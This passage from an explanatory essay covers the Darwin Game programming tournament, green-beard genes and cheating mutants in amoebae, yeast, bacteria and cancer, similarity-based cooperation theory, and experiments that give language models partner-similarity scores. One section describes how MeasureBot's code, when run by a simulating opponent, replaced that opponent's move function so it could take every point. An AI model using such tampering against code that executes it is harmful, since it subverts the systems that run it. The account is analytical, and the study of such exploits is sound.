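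Members discussed what they should have done instead. They could have compared the programs without splitlines, but different computers can mark the end of a line with different characters, so an exact comparison might have rejected true clones. They could also have required each free section to fit on a single line, but Vanilla_cabs feared that this would lead some members to submit programs that didn't work. Both proposals would have lowered the false acceptance rate but risked losing loyal members, and the alliance already seemed dangerously close to its minimum of six.

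### The official result and two faulty runs

Eight of the ten members submitted a CloneBot, and one submitted nothing. Multicore submitted the mimic, called EarlyBirdMimicBot. It used CloneBot's routine to cooperate with clones until round 90, after which it would treat them like any other program. It mostly cooperated with outsiders that would cooperate in return.

The closing post of *The Darwin Game* recounts that Measure's program, MeasureBot, led for the first twenty rounds before the mimic overtook it. All eight clones died out between rounds 43 and 49, long before their free sections were due to run. By round 1208 the mimic was the only program left.

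The organiser had published two faulty runs before this one, one of which left out a program called AbstractSpyTreeBot by mistake. According to the report on rounds 21 to 500 of *The Darwin Game*, the mimic did well in that run too, and the clones were gone by round 60. But three outsiders, including MeasureBot and a program by Mowshowitz, survived to round 500 alongside the mimic.

In the other faulty run, the game engine gave each program its own last move instead of its opponent's, as lsusr explained in *The Darwin Game Round 1*. Two clones should have alternated between 2 and 3, but one kept naming 3 and the other kept naming 2. They scored 300 and 200 over the match instead of 250 each. The alliance lost nothing overall, since every pair of clones still earned the maximum combined score of 5 points a turn.

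Outsiders did much worse, because a program that can't see its partner's moves can't easily coordinate with it. Against most outsiders, for example, Multicore's mimic treated every turn as a tie, so it kept naming 2 two-thirds of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Two programs that do this average only 2 points a turn each.

At round 30 of this run, *The Mutant Game* lists the mimic with 1,013 copies, just ahead of loyal clones with 950, 916 and 907. The next instalment reports that the last outsider died in round 46. Only the clones and the mimic were then left to compete. The mimic died out in round 243, and Taleuntum's clone won.

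### Free-riding on the attack

In both tournaments, the mimics cooperated with their allies but gained by not attacking outsiders. A loyal member that attacks an outsider loses 2.5 points a turn if the outsider resists. The attack also holds back a competitor, but that benefits every surviving program, including those that didn't attack. The mimics got this benefit from their allies' attacks without losing any points. They also had the alliance's protection, which honest cooperators lacked.

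According to a comment on rounds 21 to 500 of *The Darwin Game*, the same was true of the 2020 mimic. The mimic and the clones helped each other equally, so the mimic did not exploit them directly. The clones and the outsiders wore each other down while the mimic cooperated with both.

The timing supports this explanation. In the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot, the mimic's share declined slightly until round 10, then began to climb. CloneBot became more aggressive at the same point. Multicore's program also changed its strategy then, but in a comment on *The Darwin Game Rounds 10 to 20*, Multicore thought the clones' growing hostility was the more likely reason for the climb. Multicore wrote that without critical mass, this hostility would hurt the clones more than their opponents.

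In the run where a serious bug kept programs from seeing their partners' moves, the mimic could gain much less by cooperating with outsiders. When most outsiders were gone, it led the best clones by only a few percent. A single run with such a bug is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if the mimic's advantage came mainly from outsiders.

Multicore also considered ways of exploiting the clones. After the first turn against another clone, CloneBot simply repeated its partner's last number. A mimic that cycled through 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 would therefore have averaged 2 points a turn and held the clone to 1. But the mimic would have scored 0.5 points a turn less than by cooperating in its matches with all eight clones, while each clone would have lost 1.5 points a turn only in its matches with the mimic. In the comments on *The Darwin Game Round 1*, another participant worked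 out that this cycle benefits the mimic only if there are fewer than three clones to each mimic. Multicore also thought the loss was not worth taking against eight clones. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting the clones would have benefited a mimic however many there were.

### Other causes of the 2020 win

Besides its place in the alliance, the mimic benefited from the rule that gave programs an automatic 2.5 points a turn against their own copies, which favoured whichever program was already the most common. Suppose two programs each lose 2 points per match before they start alternating with each other, but none against their own copies. If they make up 60% and 40% of the pool, they average 249.2 and 248.8 points over 100 turns, so the larger one keeps growing. Mowshowitz, who finished third, therefore thought the game was mostly about entering the final phase with the largest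 share. The rule applied to every entrant, so it helps explain why the mimic's lead lasted but not how it got ahead.

The weak programs gave some entrants a fast start. Multicore attributed a good part of the mimic's edge to its giving way to stubborn attackers in the early rounds, when there were many of them. MeasureBot did even better in those rounds but still lost. Multicore later guessed that the best program to add to the same pool would have been one that mimicked the clones but played the early rounds as MeasureBot did.

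Multicore also persuaded two people who had no time to write their own entries to each submit a helper called PasswordBot. The helper named 3 twice, and if its opponent named 2 both times, it named 2 for the rest of the match. The mimic predicted this by running the helper's code, so it could name 3 from the third turn onwards and earn 298 points over 100 turns instead of 250. But both helpers had died out by round 7. Taleuntum ran a trial before the tournament with eight programs, including the two helpers. The mimic's early lead in that trial seemed to disappear later, and it ended roughly level with two others.

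Vanilla_cabs believed the alliance was probably instrumental in the mimic's victory. Reruns without the alliance, or without the helpers, would show how much each contributed. Multicore was interested in running such variations but doubted they would get done soon.

### MeasureBot's attack on a simulator

Measure never joined the alliance and had no access to CloneBot's code, but found another way to exploit an opponent. Zack M. Davis's AbstractSpyTreeBot chose its move by running its opponent's code and observing the move it returned. Davis had published the program a week before entries closed.

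When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran MeasureBot's code, that code searched the running functions for the program that had called it. It then replaced that program's move function with one that always returned 0, so MeasureBot could name 5 on every turn and take all the points. The code, printed in the organiser's account of the first two rounds of *The Darwin Game*, did not depend on how AbstractSpyTreeBot made its decisions, so it would have worked on any opponent that ran MeasureBot's code in the same unprotected way.

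The attack didn't decide the tournament. AbstractSpyTreeBot was one of 54 programs, and at first MeasureBot met it in only about 2% of its matches. MeasureBot owed its early lead more to how it played against the weak programs. It even lasted longer in the run without AbstractSpyTreeBot than in the official one, where AbstractSpyTreeBot died out in round 26 and MeasureBot in round 436.

The threat of such attacks seems to have discouraged other entrants from simulating their opponents, because the organiser would disqualify any program that crashed, even if its opponent's code had caused the crash. Multicore's mimic ran an opponent's code only if the code contained no more than two opening parentheses, which left little room for anything harmful. This rule was so strict that the mimic only ever simulated its own two helpers.

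## Cheating mutants among cells that recognise their own kind

People wrote the mimics in the tournaments, but in living cells mutations produce mimics by chance, and any that leave more descendants than their neighbours will spread. Even so, some amoebae, yeasts and bacteria mainly help cells that carry the same version of a particular gene. Biologists have mixed such cells with mutants that take the help without giving any, called cheats, and measured which do better.

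### Hamilton's rule and the green-beard gene

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour a gene that makes its carriers help others at a cost to themselves. The helper has fewer offspring, but the recipient has more and may carry the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads when

**rb > c,**

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, explain relatedness as the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for clones. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping spreads if r is above 1/3.

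The same condition determines when a defecting mimic fails in the donation game, even if it always passes as a copy. Suppose relatives tend to stay together, so a rare mimic meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a resident. It earns 0 from other mimics and b from residents, for an average of (1 − r)b. Residents almost always meet each other and earn b − c. The mimic therefore earns less than residents when (1 − r)b < b − c, which simplifies to rb > c. If b = 3, c = 1 and half of a mimic's partners are its own kind, it earns 1.5 while residents earn 2.

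Hamilton also described a gene that could make its carriers help each other even when they aren't family. It would have to give its carriers a visible mark, let them perceive that mark in others, and make them help anyone who has it. Hamilton called this a "supergene" (Koliofotis 2021, *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*). It is now usually called a green-beard gene, after Richard Dawkins's example in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) of a gene that gives people green beards and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. Two strangers who carry the gene have a relatedness of 1 at that gene, however much their other genes differ.

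### Falsebeards and genetic linkage

A falsebeard is a mutant that has the mark but doesn't help. Like the imitators that copied a handshake, it spreads until the mark no longer predicts who will help.

If separate genes produce the mark and the helping, sexual reproduction can create falsebeards without a new mutation. Chromosomes exchange pieces when they recombine, so offspring can inherit the gene for the mark without the gene for helping. This happens less often when the two genes lie close together on a chromosome, which biologists call linkage.

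In the red fire ant, the gene Gp-9 comes in two versions, B and b. Keller and Ross discovered in 1998 that workers carrying b kill queens that have only B but spare queens that carry b. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* (Trubenová and Hager, 2019) reports that the workers appear to tell them apart by an odour on the queen's body. This green beard spreads because killing queens without the mark leaves more room for those with it. *The social supergene dates back to the speciation time* describes Gp-9 as one of a complex of genes in a region of about 13.8 million DNA base pairs that does not recombine. Offspring therefore inherit the whole region as a unit, which is an extreme form of linkage.

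Even with perfect linkage, a mutation can disable the helping gene and leave the mark intact. A single gene that produces both is safer, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model of tags, because a mutation that removes the help will often alter the mark too. But a mutation in another gene could still block the help without affecting the mark.

Koliofotis applies this distinction to human emotions. The economist Robert Frank had proposed that signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, reveal who will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. His model gave all cooperators one mark and all defectors another, so it left out defectors with the cooperators' mark. Koliofotis replies that the same emotion causes both the sign and the behaviour, so a person could not lose one without the other. This argument holds only if nothing intervenes between the emotion and the behaviour. Howard's shared subroutine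 has the same weakness, since a program can include it and then reverse its output.

Helping can start to spread even if it is only loosely associated with the mark. Trubenová and Hager modelled randomly formed groups whose members help more when their companions have a stronger mark. In a group of 15, suppose each unit of help takes 1 from the helper and gives 1 to each of the other 14 members. With equal genetic variation in both traits and the paper's standard strength of response to the mark, their formula requires a correlation between mark and help of only 1/14, or about 0.07. But when they added a single cheat after 500 generations, the strength of the initial correlation made no visible difference to how often the cheat took over.

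### When the mark is also the help

Some yeast cells clump together under stress, so that the outer cells shield the inner ones. In budding yeast, cells with an active FLO1 gene make a sticky protein, Flo1, and grow more slowly as a result. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* points out that Flo1 sticks to a sugar found on all yeast cells. A mutant can therefore stop making Flo1 and still join the clump. Another yeast protein, Flo11, holds two cells together only if both make it. A mutant that stops making Flo11 is therefore excluded from the group, because the protein it no longer contributes is also the one that other cells recognise.

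Fission yeast falls between these two cases. Its gene gsf2 also produces a sticky protein, and acid switches the gene on. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, Wu and Han (2026) compared mutants that lacked gsf2 with cells they had engineered to make the protein on demand. In normal conditions the producers grew more slowly than the mutants, but in acid they grew faster and reached a higher density.

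The mutants did some harm. When Wu and Han grew equal numbers of producers and mutants together in acid, the producers reached significantly less than half the density they had reached alone. But most mutants stayed outside the clumps. After 36 hours of a mixing experiment in normal conditions, producers made up more than 80% of the clumped cells and less than 20% of those floating free. When mutants started at about 1% of the population, their share stayed about the same in normal conditions and fell in acid.

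These producers may have excluded mutants better than ordinary yeast does. When the producers were unmodified cells, many of the mutants ended up inside the clumps. Eight of 36 natural strains also had a version of gsf2 that probably doesn't work, so yeast can evidently survive in nature without a working one.

### The social amoeba

The best-studied green beard belongs to *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that lives as single cells. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a slug, which forms a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 80% of the cells become spores, and the other 20% die building the stalk, which helps the spores disperse. A cell that avoids joining the stalk can benefit from it without dying.

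Two neighbouring genes influence which cells develop together. One, tgrC1, produces a signal protein on the cell's surface, and the other, tgrB1, produces the receptor that binds to it. Both genes come in many versions, and the receptor binds most strongly to the matching version of the signal. Cells with matching versions develop together, while others tend to sort into separate groups.

In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) tested whether the receptor also makes cells help. They mixed ordinary cells with an equal number of mutants whose receptor stays active even without a signal. The mutants gathered where the stalk forms, and the ordinary cells made 24% more spores than they did without the mutants. With a second mutation of this kind, the increase was 33%. The mutants' own spore production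 did not fall significantly, which is surprising if they were sacrificing themselves. This may be because they drew in cells that would otherwise have contributed to neither spores nor stalk.

The researchers then disabled tgrB1 and left the signal gene in place, which made the cells falsebeards. On their own, seven million of these mutants made fewer than 200,000 spores, a success rate below 3%. In an equal mixture with ordinary cells, they made 1.4 million, more than seven times as many after adjusting for cell numbers. They mostly avoided the stalk, and the ordinary cells' spore production fell by 24%. Spore production by cells with the permanently active receptor fell further, from 4.9 million to 3.1 million, when they were mixed with the same mutants.

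To test whether cheating depends on the signal, Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues used two versions of the gene pair, named AX4 and QS31 after the strains they came from. They put each version into cells of the same laboratory strain, so the cells were otherwise alike, and mixed each type of cell with mutants that lacked the receptor.

| Mutant's signal | Partner's gene pair | Does the mutant cheat? |
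|---|---|---|
| AX4 | AX4 | Yes |
| QS31 | QS31 | Yes |
| AX4 | QS31 | No |
| QS31 | AX4 | No |
| None | AX4 | No |

The mutants exploited only partners with the matching version. Losing the signal as well as the receptor removed the advantage altogether.

It is less clear whether these mutants could take over. *Dictyostelium* researchers usually define a cheat as a strain that makes more than its fair share of spores. In equal mixtures with ordinary cells, the mutants made no more than half the spores, so Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues call them partial cheats. The mutants benefit from ordinary cells and harm them, but don't outcompete them at that ratio. A rare mutant among ordinary cells might do better, but an experiment with equal mixtures can't test that.

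### Cheats that fail among their own kind

A single mutation in tgrB1 is enough to make a falsebeard, so the close linkage of the two genes offers little protection. But the mutants need the receptor for their own development. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues propose that ordinary cells supply signals that allow the mutants to form spores. In a group made up almost entirely of mutants, those signals are missing. The researchers suggest that selection removes the mutants in such groups, which would explain why none of the natural strains sequenced so far have these mutations.

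This protection depends on how often mutants end up together. Howe and colleagues report an average relatedness of 0.98 among the cells that gather in natural *D. discoideum* populations. With that figure, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a defecting mimic earns only 0.06 on average, compared with 2 for a resident. They also describe experiments that forced selection to act within groups, in which cheats that contributed less to the stalk spread. Selection between groups normally suppresses these cheats.

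In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, little protection against cheats remains when groups are thoroughly mixed. Its cells release pyoverdine, a molecule that captures iron, and any cell with the right receptor can take up the iron. There are several types of pyoverdine, each with its own receptor, so producers mainly help cells of their own type without needing to inspect their neighbours. A cheat keeps the receptor but stops making pyoverdine.

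In *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Stilwell, Lowe and Buckling (2018) grew two strains with different types of pyoverdine until each gave rise to a cheat. Both cheats grew more slowly on their own than the producers they came from. In well-mixed broth, they still eliminated producers of their own type in every trial, because the mixing kept supplying them with other cells' pyoverdine. In soil compost, populations that started with producers and cheats kept more of their ability to capture iron in still containers than in shaken ones.

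### Many versions of the mark

A cheat that can exploit only cells with one version of a mark leaves cells with other versions unharmed. In Stilwell and colleagues' broth, cheats competing against producers of the other type died out in 11 of 12 trials. When both types of producer competed but only one had its matching cheat present, the other type won all 12 trials. If cheats are common wherever their matching mark is common, cells with a rare mark should have an advantage, and many marks should persist.

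Stilwell and colleagues did not find this in their longer experiments. In well-mixed broth containing both producers and both cheats, the cheats outcompeted both producers. On agar plates and in compost, one strain came to dominate whether or not cheats were present, apparently because it was a better competitor in general. Protection against a particular cheat isn't enough to preserve a mark if its carriers are at a large disadvantage for other reasons.

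Cheats may also acquire several receptors and exploit more than one type of producer. Some natural strains of *P. aeruginosa* can already take up other strains' pyoverdine. Not all strains can, and Stilwell and colleagues suggest one reason is that rival bacteria make toxins that enter through pyoverdine receptors, so each additional receptor may expose a cell to another toxin.

In *Dictyostelium*, variety is much greater. In *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017) studied 20 strains from one area of North Carolina and found 18 versions of tgrB1 and 18 of tgrC1. No two strains had the same combination. They mixed strains in pairs on sand, with a fluorescent dye in one strain of each pair, and counted the glowing spores in each fruiting body. The strains separated significantly in 167 of 207 pairings.

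Overall genetic difference did not predict how strongly two strains sorted (correlation 0.09), but difference in the tgr genes did (0.49). Gruenheit and colleagues also used bacteria to make the proteins that these genes encode in four strains, and measured how strongly they bound to each other. Across the six pairings, weaker binding went with stronger sorting (−0.98). Sorting therefore seems to follow this pair of genes much more closely than general kinship.

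This variety limits the damage from cheats with mutations elsewhere in the genome. Some of these cheats make plenty of spores alone and still take more than their share in mixtures, so they aren't held back by doing badly among their own kind. But they still have both tgr genes, and strains with incompatible versions can exclude them. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this recognition protected cooperators from such cheats.

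It is less certain that cheats caused the variety. When Gruenheit and colleagues made strains that normally sort apart develop together on agar, the combined slugs travelled less far than expected. Selection could therefore favour sorting even if neither strain cheats, because sorting avoids this loss. They also found signs that selection favours variety in parts of the two proteins. But Holland, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Hypermutable hotspot enables the rapid evolution of self/non-self recognition genes in Dictyostelium*, compared genomes from several species and found no strong evidence of selection on the two genes. The genes lie in a region where DNA repeatedly duplicates, recombines and changes position, so new versions arise unusually often. Cheats have to match these changing marks whether or not cheating caused the variety.

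### Cancer and the animal body

Most of an animal's cells cooperate without comparing marks, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. Apart from new mutations, their relatedness is 1, so Hamilton's rule favours any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. Most cells even give up passing on their genes to the animal's offspring, which only the germline (the cells that produce eggs and sperm) can do.

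*Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on. Cells limit their division, die when the body needs them to, share resources, specialise, maintain the material around them and stay close together. Each of these can break down in cancer. For example, a cell that ignores signals to stop dividing still receives oxygen and nutrients through the body's blood vessels. Cancer cells that spread from their original tissue no longer stay close to the cells they once cooperated with.

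A cancer cell may differ from its neighbours by only a few mutations. Howe and colleagues note that this can be enough for serious conflict, because the relatedness that matters is at the gene controlling the behaviour. When a mutation first appears, no other cell in the body carries it, so relatedness at that gene is 0 even if the rest of the genome is identical. The other cells keep cooperating with the mutant.

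Starting each generation from a single cell limits how long such mutants can last. If an egg or sperm carries the mutation, every cell of the offspring inherits it, so the mutants have no ordinary cells to exploit. Selection then acts on the whole animal. Howe and colleagues give an example from human sperm production, where some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide more. The mutant cells outcompete ordinary ones in the father's body, so the mutations become more common as men age. Children who inherit one of these mutations carry it in every cell, and it causes developmental disorders.

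Many animals also separate the germline early. The roundworm *C. elegans* does so after four cell divisions. A mutation that arises later outside the germline may still cause a tumour, but it can't enter the eggs or sperm, so it dies with the animal.

Neither safeguard removes a tumour from a living body. Maley and colleagues point out that cells in a body can't move away from a cheat, so animals need ways to detect and remove cheats. The immune system does some of this, and damaged cells can destroy themselves. Howe and colleagues compare this policing to honeybee workers removing eggs laid by other workers.

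Some animals have weaker safeguards. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding, so its offspring start from many cells. One strain of flatworm, kept in laboratories for decades, reproduces only by splitting and seems to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. Howe and colleagues report little open conflict in such animals but say that biologists have collected few data. Conflict is clearer in *Botryllus*, a marine animal whose neighbouring colonies can fuse. After fusion, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and survive only in its stem cells and reproductive organs. The fused colonies' cells come from different eggs, so they lack the high relatedness that normally aligns cells' interests.

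### Are tumours really cheats?

Howe and colleagues dispute the usual description of cancer cells as cheats. A bacterium that stops making pyoverdine can leave descendants for many generations, whereas most cancers die with their host. Complex adaptations therefore have little time to evolve inside a tumour, and conditions vary too much across it for selection to act in a consistent direction. Bodies, by contrast, have evolved defences over many generations, and cancers tend to arise where those defences are weakest. A few cancers that spread between animals, including some in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, are exceptions. They can keep evolving after their first host dies, and some have adaptations that help them avoid their hosts' defences.

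The disagreement is partly about definitions. Cancer cells are defecting mimics within one body, because they benefit from other cells' restraint while dropping their own, but they usually can't become the ancestors of future animals.

Another objection is that tumour cells often cooperate. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reviews cases in which two kinds of cancer cell grow or spread better together than either does alone. It also suggests that some cancer cells have green beards. Breast cancer cells that carry the surface protein CD44 can bind to each other in the bloodstream and form clusters, which are better at starting new tumours. Detached cells without CD44 die within two to three days if they remain alone.

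CD44 fits part of Hamilton's description, since the same protein identifies the cells and holds them together. It is less clear that any cell makes a sacrifice. The situation looks more like the Stag Hunt than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cell with CD44 improves its own chances of survival by clustering and would gain little by refusing to join.

Other cooperation inside tumours is easier to exploit. Some cancer cells release a growth factor that attracts new blood vessels, and nearby cells receive the extra oxygen and nutrients whether or not they release the factor themselves. If making such a substance takes resources a cell could use to grow, a mutant that stops making it can outgrow the cells that supply it. Capp and colleagues note that such cheats may drive the cooperating cancer cells to extinction.

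## Recognising a copy by degree of similarity

The more weakly the recognition proteins of two amoeba strains bind, the more completely the strains separate, so their recognition is a matter of degree. Agents in a game can likewise cooperate with any partner that is similar enough to them. Such an agent can cooperate with a program that differs from its own only by an extra space, which CliqueBot would reject. But it may also cooperate with a mutant that differs from the residents just enough to defect.

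### Policies that see a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* sets out the main theory. Two designers each submit a policy, as in the program game, but the policies can't read one another. Each policy chooses its move based only on a number that measures how different the two policies are. Oesterheld and colleagues call this a diff meta game. A mediator who wants the agents to cooperate might supply the number, or the agents might infer it from evidence such as a shared code base.

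Recognising a copy by degree of similarity requires much less than full transparency. Agents rarely have access to each other's complete source code, and neural networks would struggle to use it. At least one of the two networks would have to take a network as large as itself as input, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

In the simplest example, each designer chooses only a threshold θ, and the agent cooperates if the difference it sees is at most θ. That difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus some noise:

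difference = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z.

Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each agent gets its own draw.

Suppose both thresholds are 1. The gap is then 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate. Now one designer lowers their agent's threshold by a small amount δ:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now δ, so both agents see a difference that is larger by δ.
2. The partner still accepts differences up to 1, so it defects with probability δ.
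3. The mutant accepts differences only up to 1 − δ, so it defects with probability 2δ.
4. The mutant saves 2δc by defecting and loses δb because its partner defects. It does worse than before if b > 2c.

(Oesterheld and colleagues set the cost to 1 and write G for the benefit, so their condition is G > 2.) With b = 3 and c = 1, mutants with various thresholds fare as follows against a resident whose threshold is 1:

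| Mutant's threshold | Mutant cooperates | Resident cooperates | Mutant earns | Resident earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Selection works against the mutant with a threshold of 0.9, even though it earns more than the resident it meets, because residents mostly meet one another and earn 2. The mutant with a threshold of 0.5 always defects, and residents accept it half the time, so its β is 1/2. With that value, the earlier invasion condition, β > 1 − c/b, gives the same dividing line at b = 2c.

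More noise doesn't weaken cooperation here. If Z ranges from 0 to 2 and both thresholds are 2, a mutant that lowers its threshold still defects twice as often as its partner does. However, the designers may settle on less cooperation than is possible. When b is at least 2c, any equal pair of thresholds between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. With both at 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time and earns 1. If one designer raises their agent's threshold to 0.6, this opens a gap of 0.1 between the two, so that agent still cooperates half the time but its partner cooperates only 40% of the time. Thresholds of 0 or less give mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

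### Too much tolerance

Noise helps in this example because any gap then makes residents with a threshold of 1 slightly less likely to cooperate. Without noise, a less tolerant mutant could exploit the residents, as in the tides of tolerance among tagged agents.

This protection fails if the threshold is so generous that small gaps hardly matter. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and residents set their thresholds at 2 to avoid rejecting one another. They cooperate 98% of the time and earn 1.95 each. A mutant with a threshold of 1 cooperates with them 50% of the time, while they cooperate with it 84% of the time. It earns 2.02, so it can invade.

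Oesterheld and colleagues proved a stricter limit for the case where b = 2c and the noise has a single peak. In equilibrium, the thresholds must be equal and no higher than the most likely value of the noise. If the noise is normal, the agents cooperate at most half the time. A designer therefore can't remove false rejections just by making the check more lenient.

### What the measure has to detect

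The same reasoning applies to any measure of similarity. Suppose a mutation makes an agent defect with extra probability x, and the change in measured similarity makes its partner defect with extra probability y. The mutant saves cx and loses by, so the mutation doesn't pay if

**y/x > c/b.**

In the threshold example, y/x is 1/2 for small changes, which is above the 1/3 required when b = 3 and c = 1. For CliqueBot, y is 1 because any edit to the text makes its partner defect. For a tag unconnected to the policy, y is 0. A similarity measure falls between these, at a point that depends on the mutation. It has to detect the particular change that produces the defection, so general resemblance between the agents is not enough.

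The threshold example meets this condition partly because designers can submit only policies that cooperate below their threshold and defect above it, so the threshold describes the whole policy. Suppose one designer could submit an agent that has a threshold of 1 but defects on both sides of it. If the measure still compared only thresholds, the threshold would be merely a tag. The gap between this mimic and the residents would be 0, so the residents would always cooperate with it, and it would earn 3.

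A measure can avoid this by comparing what the two policies would do in many test cases, but the result then depends on which cases are chosen. Suppose the tests cover differences spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a mimic departs from the residents' policy only when it sees a difference below 0.5. Only one test in twenty reveals the departure, so the mimic looks very similar. But if there is little noise, all its games with residents fall in that range.

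### Fair outcomes from a single number

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that players who see only one number, measuring how different they are, can sustain every cooperative outcome that full transparency supports. Any outcome that gives each player more than their threat point is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both designers submit exactly the agreed policies and 1 if either submits anything else. The agents carry out the agreement at 0 and punish each other at 1. This is as strict as comparing source code, so the theorem doesn't establish that a looser measure would also keep out mimics. The measure needn't track similarity. In one of the equilibria it allows, one player always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time. The measure is 0 (alike) for these two different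 policies, but 1 (different) for two copies of the first player's policy.

A second theorem rules out such lopsided agreements for more natural measures. It applies to symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the donation game. The measure has to satisfy three conditions:

- No policy looks more similar to an agent than the agent's own copy does.
- Swapping the two players makes no difference to the measurement.
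- A designer can make an agent play any strategy while appearing as different from its partner as the measure allows, so a high difference reveals little about how an agent will act.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. If one player were getting less, that player could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents then cooperate equally often. Text comparison doesn't guarantee equal payoffs, because two designers can agree on a program that favours one of them.

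### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn these equilibria. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing its two moves with mathematical functions. One function counted as full cooperation and another as full defection, and a network could choose anything in between. Each network scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The measure compared the two networks' outputs on random inputs and added noise, so it responded to changes in how much a network defected.

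The two networks took turns learning, each adjusting its policy to do better against the other's current one. Starting from random policies, they did not cooperate in any of the 26 runs and averaged −5.26. A network gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that ignores similarity, so neither learned to cooperate.

In another 28 runs, each network first practised against exact copies of itself and against randomly generated networks. It learned to cooperate when the difference between itself and its opponent was small, and to defect as that difference grew. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, just over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

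The networks cooperated almost fully after practice, but quickly became less cooperative once each was trained to increase its own payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that practice may sometimes leave networks too ready to cooperate with opponents unlike them. Telling a copy from a random network is easy, and a network that has learned only this may still cooperate with a trained opponent rather different from itself. The ratio y/x in the condition above would then be too small.

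### Language models given a similarity score

Anyone can give a language model a similarity score in the prompt. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that without such help, recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues then told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0.

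The prompt defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. It also stated that both agents were trying to maximise their own points and had the same information. An earlier version gave only a percentage for how similar the model was to its opponent. Models interpreted this in at least three ways, from a general likeness in style or values to a correlation between the two agents' answers.

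Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two moves at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.
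- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

Even exact copies cooperate only if their shared reasoning leads them to. In one of its explanations at 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that both players would recognise defection as the dominant move, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. Two agents that accept this argument make the same choice, as expected from the score, but they earn 1 each instead of 2.

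Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the models' explanations. It found appeals to individual payoff in every setting, but hardly any to the players' combined welfare. Superrational reasoning became more common as the similarity score rose.

The responses also depended on wording. When the prompt said how different a partner was instead of how similar (30% different instead of 70% similar, for example), Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Two copies that receive differently worded reports could therefore fail to cooperate, which would raise the false rejection rate.

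### Similarity equilibria

Kundu and colleagues formally model the reasoning behind many of these choices. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that a partner with similarity s will make the same change with probability s and otherwise keep its current strategy. A shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, on that assumption, no agent expects to gain by changing. When s is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When s is 1, the agents compare only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, so they choose the best of those.

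When both players cooperate in the donation game, an agent considering defection expects to earn (1 − s)b instead of b − c. When both defect, an agent considering cooperation expects sb − c instead of 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium when s > c/b, and mutual defection is the only one when s < c/b. Diff meta games, by contrast, can have both equilibria at once.

The value of s describes only what agents assume about their partners. Unlike relatedness in Hamilton's rule, it does not lower a real mimic's payoff.

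For the payoffs in the experiment, the model predicts a switch at 50% similarity, somewhat earlier than most of the language models switched. Gemini came closer to a single sharp switch with more reasoning effort. The model's predictions were less accurate with three players. In a public goods game where the predicted switch was again at 50%, Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Some games, including a variant of rock-paper-scissors, have no similarity equilibrium for intermediate values of s.

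### Scores based on coin tosses

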